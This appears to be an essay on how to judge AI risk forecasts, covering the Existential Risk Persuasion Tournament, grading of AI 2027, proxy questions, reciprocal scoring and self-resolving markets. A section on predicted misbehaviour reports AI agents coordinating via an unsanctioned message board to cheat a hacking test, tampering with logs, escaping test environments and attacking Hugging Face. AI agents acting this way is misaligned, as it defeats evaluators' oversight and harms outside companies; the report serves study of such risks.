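Milestones are the easiest to check, but some still need a judge. The Olympiad's rules determine who gets a gold medal, but no rule determines when AI becomes "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* mentions a question whose answer depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of a panel vote that it has. Milestones may also become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report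 for the independent evaluator METR that the abilities AI systems use in AI research are getting harder to measure.

The claim that AI risk is negligible is as hard to score as the claim that it is high, because both give a probability for the same event by the same date. The reassuring claim also rests on shorter-range predictions, such as that AI progress will slow down or that developers will catch misbehaviour before it does much damage. Those predictions can turn out wrong within a few years, as can the early parts of a warning.

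### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected short-range and long-range forecasts from the same people, which makes it possible to compare the two. From June through October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics gave probabilities of global disasters and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They worked in teams and could earn money by persuading others as well as by being accurate. Here are the median estimates of what will happen by 2100:

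| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI come from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few people changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is.

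The exact numbers on both sides may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world. The format of the question also mattered. In a separate survey of the public, estimates given as odds were about a million times lower than those given as percentages. One of the institute's employees thought that this affected the tournament's participants less, since they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. But even a much smaller effect could change the figures in the table a great deal. Karger says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

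### How the short-range forecasts did

By the time of its 2025 scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened, and how strongly each result favours the experts:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
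| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their likelihood ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

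The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may overestimate progress in the technologies they study, and with AI that happened to bring them closer to the truth.

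Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend.

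### Why the best forecasters can't settle the argument

To see whether forecasters' accuracy so far could help people decide whose risk estimates to trust, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant, so the accuracy results give little reason to favor either higher or lower estimates.

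This doesn't prove that skill and views on risk are unrelated. Scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern is 0.3, and luck accounts for 70% of the variance in scores. We should then expect to measure a correlation of 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a study of this size would miss the real relationship almost half the time. Scoring people on more resolved questions would reduce the role of luck.

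A longer record might still not answer the right question. The chance of an AI catastrophe can be split into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI arrives)

Forecasts of benchmark scores mostly test the first factor. The disagreement is mostly about the second, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in the adversarial collaboration described earlier. Among its 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Yet according to Karger, they gave almost the same chance (88% and 90%) that by then AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, the groups' figures for the second factor are:

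- Concerned: 0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 23%
- Sceptical: 0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

The groups nearly agree on whether powerful AI will arrive, but their estimates of the chance that it would be disastrous differ by a factor of about 170. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still have no special insight into whether powerful AI would be disastrous.

The speed of progress does have some bearing on risk, however. When the same people considered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of disasters, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause one and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics also saw a risk from AI, but thought any disaster was a long way off. If AI is arriving sooner than they expected, they have some reason to raise their estimate of the risk by 2100. How much depends on why they expected a disaster to take so long, since they already thought powerful AI would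 probably exist by 2100.

The superforecasters had earlier done well at forecasting geopolitics, and they did poorly at forecasting AI progress, but neither result shows whether their low estimates of AI risk or the experts' higher ones are right.

### Progress that came faster than expected

Since the tournament, forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate what AI systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute began a second project in 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month. The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, checked some of its forecasts against events in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports these results, along with errors of his own:

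| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

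Interim results like these tend to exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as an AI system beats it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But neither point can explain an error as large as the gap between 32% and 94%.

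The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, until about 2054. Experts on the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. In September 2026 AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called that prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus's dismissal was also a forecast, and it proved wrong within about 14 months. But one correct prediction does not make Schmidt a good forecaster, for the reasons the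 simulated tournaments showed.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

The panel has since revised its views. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed it again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and experts 9%. Superforecasters who took part in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, apparently in response to the feedback.

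Even the revised forecasts were soon out of date. Survey respondents predicted the longest software task that AI systems could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

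People who worry about AI also underestimated parts of its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as extinction. Here are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
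|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified score (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on two of the three tests, but they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached and about three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Company ratings are a convenient way to score forecasts, but the company can change them. A related question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI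 dropped that category from its framework.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on near-term questions as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, the scores gave no reason to prefer either view of the longer term.

### Forecasts that failed or came too early

Some of the best-known predictions about AI came true late or not at all. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and marked four of them as misses:

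- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who now warns of extinction, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Only one of the five forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, was right. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent forecasts, which are likely to be extreme. Todd judges company leaders less harshly and thinks they were only a little too early. He estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is small for an investor but could be large for a government deciding how much time it has to prepare.

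Longer lists of forecasts give a more mixed picture. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for predictions of unlikely events and poor for predictions of likely ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's major predictions, three were on track by mid-2026, two remained open, two were too early to grade and one, that freely available models would fade in importance, was clearly wrong. In an older contest on Metaculus, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress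 Tournament*.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed warnings about AI and one of the easiest to check. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, although their median dates were later.

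Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, have compared it with events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best system scored 74.5%.

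The scenario ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the same events would take about 51 months (33/0.65) and finish in mid-2029. At 90%, they would take about 37 months and finish in spring 2028.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A simple average of all 15 would have given a more favorable 75%. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July as more data arrived. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

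In November they changed their minds more sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months before, the chance of this was less than 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

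The evidence for that change is less firm than a test score. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the share due to AI was a guess. But the episode counts against the idea that people who warn about AI always expect too much of it, because this group published a scenario that at first proved too fast and then a model that may have proved too slow.

None of these grades tests the scenario's two endings, one of which is more hopeful than the other. Both endings follow the same early milestones, so even if AI is developing about as fast as the scenario described, that isn't evidence about which ending is more likely.

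### Misbehaviour that people predicted

People who warn about AI risk also predict how AI systems will behave before those systems can do serious harm. They often predict that systems trained to get high scores will learn to cheat and to hide it. They argue that if developers can't prevent this in a test, developers may not be able to prevent it when a more capable system controls something important.

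In July 2026 OpenAI's agents cheated on a large scale during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

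The Hugging Face incident was an extreme case of a familiar problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

People who had expected trouble disagree about how much of this they foresaw. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she was "very wrong about" when she began investigating. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers, and did not expect hundreds of isolated agents to organize themselves. Her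 surprise is worth taking seriously because she came third out of the 421 forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI scored.

Both reactions make sense if we separate the general prediction from the details. *AI 2027* had described agents that would lie to get better ratings, though only "in a few rigged demos", and would be good at hacking. It also predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. When the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded that prediction, it named a possible counterexample, an episode in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Here is how three developments compare with what people had said beforehand:

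| Development | Earlier prediction | Does it separate high-risk from low-risk views? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents cheat on tests | Yes, in general terms | Only a little, because many sceptics could also expect it |
| AI gives non-experts meaningful help with biological or similar weapons | Yes, but the mostly worried forecasters gave it only 30% for 2025 | Partly, because it makes misuse more likely but says little about whether AI will turn on people |
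| Hundreds of isolated agents coordinate an attack on an outside company | Not at this scale by Cotra | Perhaps more than the others, if sceptics thought it much less likely |

A sceptic can blame the cheating on a badly designed test, and point out that the agents were trying to get a high score, not power, and that people found out what they had done. Someone more concerned can reply that the agents broke into a real company just to get a score, and that attempts to tamper with logs would be harder to catch in more capable systems. The incident is evidence for the concerned view only to the extent that it was more likely to happen if that view is right than if it is wrong.

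A listener who gives equal weight to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, would estimate it at about 10%. If the concerned view implied a 90% chance of serious cheating on tests by 2026 and the sceptical view implied 60%, seeing the cheating would move the odds to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the concerned view, and the listener's estimate to about 12%. If the views implied chances of 10% and 1% for a coordinated attack like the one on Hugging Face, seeing that attack alone would move the odds to 10 to 1 and the estimate to about 18%.

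Those four probabilities are invented, and the result depends on them. Unless both camps wrote down their real probabilities before July 2026, each can now claim that the incident is what it would have expected. The incident also falls short of the one finding that sceptics in the collaboration said would greatly raise their estimates, which was an independent body concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

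A fair tally would also need to include failed predictions. An AI agent that breaks into a company makes the news, but a predicted form of misbehaviour that never appears does not. Counting only incidents would favour the people who gave warnings, and counting only years without incidents would have the opposite bias.

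## Ways to judge a long-range forecast before its date

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, so researchers have looked for other things to check. The most direct is a proxy question that resolves soon. The adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics was largely a search for good proxy questions.

### What would change each side's mind by 2030

The 22 participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for questions that might narrow the disagreement. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for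 such questions. The researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it did. From those answers, the researchers calculated the implied chance of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Here are the medians for six of the questions. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

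| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
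| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together exactly.

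The METR question would do most to reduce disagreement. There are 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, and some version of this question was the best one for 49 of those pairs. The runner-up was best for only seven. Even so, it would close very little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
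|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael will disagree more if METR finds the abilities and less if it doesn't, because Yael would then worry less. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly bigger reduction of about 5%, to 21.48 points, apparently because they took the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

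The table also shows which developments should barely change the participants' estimates of extinction risk. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which both groups would probably have thought unlikely in 2023. But by their own figures, success in mathematics should hardly affect the sceptics' estimates and should slightly lower the concerned group's. The median participant in each group also saw no relevance in two much-debated questions, whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release.

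Each group would learn most from a change of mind on its own side. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would not move at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds, so the expected effect of the question about alignment researchers was to widen the disagreement.

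Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the concerned group's median estimate had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

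Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Someone who expects this shift to take four centuries can see a great deal of progress by 2030 without feeling contradicted.

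The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that people who disagree this much probably wouldn't expect any single question to bring them much closer. If they knew of one, they would already disagree less. The team later published its findings in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

A proxy question can still be useful to a listener who belongs to neither camp. Suppose the listener gives the two groups equal weight and so, on the figures for the METR question, starts by putting the chance of catastrophe at about 12%. If METR finds the abilities, the odds that the concerned group has the better picture of AI rise to 25 to 1, because that group gave the finding a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. The listener's estimate of catastrophe then rises to about 24%. If METR doesn't find them, the estimate falls to about 10%.

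These figures reflect all of each group's views taken together, but a listener could agree with the concerned group about what AI can do and with the sceptics about how well people would respond. One sceptic argued that the abilities might exist "only barely", and that finding them would lead people to improve their safeguards. A listener who agreed might end up near the sceptics' 1%.

### A limit on how far a sign can move a forecast

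Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can't expect much from any single sign, for a simple mathematical reason. A catastrophe must come either with the sign or without it, so

P(catastrophe) = P(sign) × P(catastrophe | sign) + P(no sign) × P(catastrophe | no sign)

The last term can't be negative, so P(catastrophe) is at least P(sign) × P(catastrophe | sign). Dividing both sides by P(sign) gives the limit:

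P(catastrophe | sign) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(sign)

If a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of a sign at 10%, seeing the sign can't raise the estimate of catastrophe above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one reason their proxy questions had so little effect on the sceptics. There were other reasons too, because the median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance, which would have allowed a rise to 10%, but the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe after such a finding was only 1%.

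People can easily break this rule without noticing. In an example adapted from the public debate, an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if AI helped someone carry out a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. Here are their figures:

| | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance of the attack | Chance of catastrophe after the attack | Limit |
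|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 80% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

The pessimist's numbers are consistent, and imply an estimate of 9.2% if the attack doesn't happen. The optimist's numbers are inconsistent, because if an attack with a 1% chance would raise the estimate to one in a thousand, the current estimate must be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The optimist could keep the estimate of one in a million by putting the chance of the attack at 0.1% or less.

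Reassuring signs have a similar limit, because the same rule applies to the chance that no catastrophe happens. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% is 90% sure that AI developers will pass some safety test. If the developers pass, the chance of no catastrophe can rise from 80% to at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, so the estimate of risk should still be at least 11%. Someone who promises to stop worrying after good news they already expect is as inconsistent as the optimist.

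A combination of signs could have a much larger effect than any single sign, but the collaboration did not collect forecasts for combinations. The limit would still apply, so a sceptic at 0.1% could consistently move to 50% only after a set of events to which they had given at most a 0.2% chance of all happening.

A listener can check a forecast for contradictions on the day it comes out, provided the forecaster says what would change it and how likely that is. This check doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate. Someone who puts the chance of an event at one in a million and insists that nothing could change that estimate will pass, even if the estimate is wrong.

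### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Each camp most wanted to know what its own peers would think, so perhaps forecasts could be scored against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. If the other group's members are skilled and working hard, their median should be close to the truth, so the best way to predict it is to work out the truth as well.

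Forecasters can also win the reward without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once everyone expects the same answer, nobody gains by giving another. But if Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone will, they have to do it too in order to win. This assumes that people who work hard will arrive at the same answer.

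Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with real answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some competed for prizes under ordinary Brier scoring. Others competed to match a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that accuracy would not affect its pay. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a lower number means greater accuracy:

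| Group | Participants | Error of the best guess | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who had to match the panel gave best guesses about as accurate as those of people scored against the outcome. They did slightly worse when the measure included the range of values they thought possible (p = 0.03). Both groups did better than the control group.

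That is encouraging, but the test was easier than a forecast for 2100. The superforecasters had a reason to get it right because they were competing for a prize that depended on what happened. With a question about extinction, the panel can't earn a prize for being right either, so everyone would be predicting other people's predictions.

Karger and colleagues also used the method on questions whose answers would never be known. They asked two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The difference between the forecasts with and without a policy is an estimate of its effect on deaths.

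The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. If the question were how many people would die if the government required masks at some point, a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still give a higher number than without the requirement. Asking about immediate adoption removes most of that problem.

The two teams converged, and Karger and colleagues say that the resulting recommendations stand up to scrutiny "even with the benefit of hindsight". The teams' agreement is weak evidence because the prize rewarded agreement. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt. The Covid exercise shows that the method can produce a usable ranking of policies during a crisis, but the evidence for its accuracy comes from the questions about oil prices and temperatures.

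In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring might help with forecasts that take too long to score. But they say that it doesn't get around two other problems, which are that extinction from AI resembles no past event and that track records reveal little about who exaggerates very rare risks. They also warn, about combining forecasts in general, that most forecasters may share the same biases. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't correct a shared bias either, and the model in *Reciprocal Scoring* helps to show why. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. If *t* is the forecaster's own best estimate and *m* is the answer they expect from the others, the best forecast to submit is

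*f* = (*αt* + *πm*) / (*α* + *π*)

In the model, everyone's evidence is unbiased, so forecasters expect the others to agree with them on average, and they report what they believe. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 6%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The forecaster then does best by submitting (2 + 3 × 6)/4, or 5%. A larger prize would encourage more work, as intended, but would also pull the forecast closer to 6%.

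A panel biased toward low numbers would go uncorrected just as easily. A forecaster paid to match the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would estimate the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.38%, while one paid to match the experts would estimate it at about 3%. The organiser's choice of panel could therefore largely determine the result.

Karger and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a bias, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But most of that evidence covers questions that resolved within two years, so it doesn't rule out a bias in a panel's forecasts about extinction.

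Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's long-range forecasts and then published the medians. Anyone who enters a similar contest can now look up 0.38% or 3% and expect others to do the same. If new evidence justified doubling the estimate, a forecaster who did so could lose money to those who copied the old figure. Organisers can make cheating and laziness harder by asking for written reasons, keeping the teams anonymous and comparing more than two of them, but these measures don't reveal an error that everyone shares.

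Another objection is that hard work may not lead people to the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for AI, because they think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. The adversarial collaboration partly supports them, since weeks of work hardly changed either group's views. But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the point, because the sceptics named several events that would raise their estimates about tenfold.

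In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about threats to humanity. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if the gains in information were modest and extended only one to five years ahead. The test on short-range questions is better evidence for this cautious case than for a claim to know the risk by 2100.

### A market that settles itself

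Prediction markets have the same difficulty with distant events, because traders normally have to wait for the outcome to collect their winnings. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays people without ever learning the outcome. It works as follows:

1. The organiser announces a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and announces a new probability.
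3. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. The chance of closing is small and always the same.
4. When the market closes, the last forecast becomes the answer key.
5. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment that depends on how far they moved the previous forecast toward the last one.

If the previous forecast was *b*, the new one is *p* and the last one is *r*, the payment is proportional to

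*r* ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*))

A forecaster earns the improvement in the log score over the previous forecast, averaged over the two possible outcomes as if the market's closing forecast, *r*, were the true chance. For example, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 units if the market closes at 30%, and loses 0.04 if it closes at 10%. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

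The random closing and the flat fee are meant to prevent manipulation. A forecaster who knew the market was about to close could exaggerate, sway the last person, and earn more for seeming to agree with them. If enough people forecast between that forecaster and the last person, each bringing new evidence, the exaggeration has little effect. If an organiser wants about 40 paid forecasts and needs a gap of ten people, the chance of closing after each forecast should be 1/50, or 2%. Each forecaster then has about an 18% chance of getting only the flat fee.

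Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays them nothing. Payment no longer depends on whether humanity survives, which solves the problem of the employee who was paid for a bankruptcy forecast only if the firm stayed in business.

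The proof assumes that forecasters share a common prior, so they would give the same probability if they had the same evidence. It also assumes that, given the true outcome, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. Neither assumption seems true of forecasts about AI risk. Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates and understood each other's reasons, but still ended up far apart. They probably had different priors, or didn't reason in the way the theorem assumes. Forecasters also read many of the same essays, so a market could count one argument many times.

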